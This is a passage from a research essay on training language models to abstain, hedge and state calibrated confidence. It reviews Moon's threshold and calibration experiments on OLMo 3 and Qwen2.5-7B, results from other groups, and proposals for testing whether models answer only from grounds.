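The model should have answered most often at a threshold of 0.3, but it answered less often there than at 0.5. It had probably learned how to respond to particular prompts without learning what the number means. A second version, trained at four thresholds, improved on this. It answered 64% of questions at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, and at the unseen thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 it did better than it would have by never answering. It still failed the test Moon had set in advance, mainly because its choices didn't follow its training rule closely enough.

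Both versions were fragile. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to a prompt with a threshold of 0.75 raised the share of questions the first version answered from 1% to over 93%, and it had a similar effect on the second. An engineer who added it to get short answers would have removed the caution without knowing it.

Results from other groups that Moon reviews are similarly mixed. One attempt at reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards, left the model's decisions insensitive to the threshold stated in the prompt. Another found that such training can produce a model that always abstains. But Mohamadi and colleagues (2025) trained a separate model for each penalty, and at high penalties these models outperformed a threshold applied from outside. A designer who knows the stakes in advance may therefore do better to train for them than to rely on a threshold in the prompt.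 This approach would suit the pump robot much better than a general-purpose chatbot, because the robot's maker knows roughly what an overheated pump costs.

Moon also trained OLMo 3 to state more accurate confidence. Two of the three trained models gave "29%" as their confidence for about 99% of their answers. A constant number can be roughly calibrated on average, but users can't use it to tell which answers to trust. The same training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which learned to use 14 different values. Answering only when its stated confidence met a threshold of 0.75 did better than never answering. That was a single run, so it shows only that the training doesn't always fail.

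### Hedges that nobody scores

Most of these experiments let a model answer or abstain, but not hedge. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories of correct, incorrect and abstaining leave out hedges such as "I would guess". So there is much less evidence about whether a model's hedges match its grounds than about whether it abstains at the right times.

Deciding whether a reply is an abstention can be difficult. In Moon's runs without the "I abstain" line, about 13% of replies declared an abstention in their first sentence. The language model that graded the replies counted another 8% as abstentions based on later sentences. For OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, nearly every abstention was of this second kind, and a simple rule that looked for a declaration found almost none. A user skimming such a reply might well take the first sentence as a plain answer.

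A numerical confidence score avoids the vagueness of "probably", but calibration is not a sufficient test. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always answers falsely with 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated. A model that always answers correctly with 0% confidence has the worst possible calibration error. The first model would be harmless to readers who took its confidence scores seriously, but many don't, so it would do better to withhold those answers.

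A hedged answer therefore needs separate checks on whether its phrase or number matches how often such claims are true and whether it is still worth giving at that level of confidence. I-CALM addresses both to some extent. It withheld many errors and reduced the average gap between GPT-5 mini's stated confidence and its accuracy from 17 percentage points to 10. For Llama, the gap fell only from 53 to 45, so its stated confidence would still badly mislead anyone who relied on it.

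### Grounds, or only a forecast of error?

Researchers judge nearly all these methods by whether the model withholds answers that turn out to be wrong, not by whether it withholds answers it lacks grounds for. In effect, they apply something like the truth norm, so a lucky guess counts as a success. A model could score well by learning that answers about obscure singers are usually wrong, just as the diagnostic program judged bearings by the factory's odds.

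Moon's training experiment tested whether OLMo 3 had learned to consult its own knowledge. If it had, training it on estimates of its own accuracy should have worked better than training it on estimates of another model's. It didn't, and a policy based on how often other models got each question right chose equally well. Moon concludes that OLMo 3 had learned which questions are generally hard. Qwen2.5-7B did benefit from estimates of its own accuracy, though only by a small margin and in one run.

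Şenol's method makes the model list the information it needs before it answers, which looks more like a check of grounds. But the same model scores its own support for each item, and nobody compares those scores with any document, so it may be rating how familiar the claims sound. The Moore's paradox experiment gives another reason for doubt, since most models judged what a speaker would say by her beliefs rather than her evidence.

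The study by Nguyen and colleagues comes closest to measuring grounds, because removing a document that a question depends on takes away the support for an answer and so changes the correct response, even if the model could have guessed the answer. Their classifier also outperformed the models' own decisions by about 7 percentage points on average on two sets of questions it hadn't been trained on, so it had learned more than the quirks of its training questions.

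A fuller test would vary whether a claim is true independently of whether the model has support for it. Researchers could use facts that can't have appeared in the model's training data, and give it a reliable-looking document that supports a false claim, one that supports a true claim, or no document. A model that asserted only what it had grounds for would treat the two documents alike and abstain without one, even where a guess would have been right. It would lose points on ordinary accuracy measures for both the false answer and the abstention.
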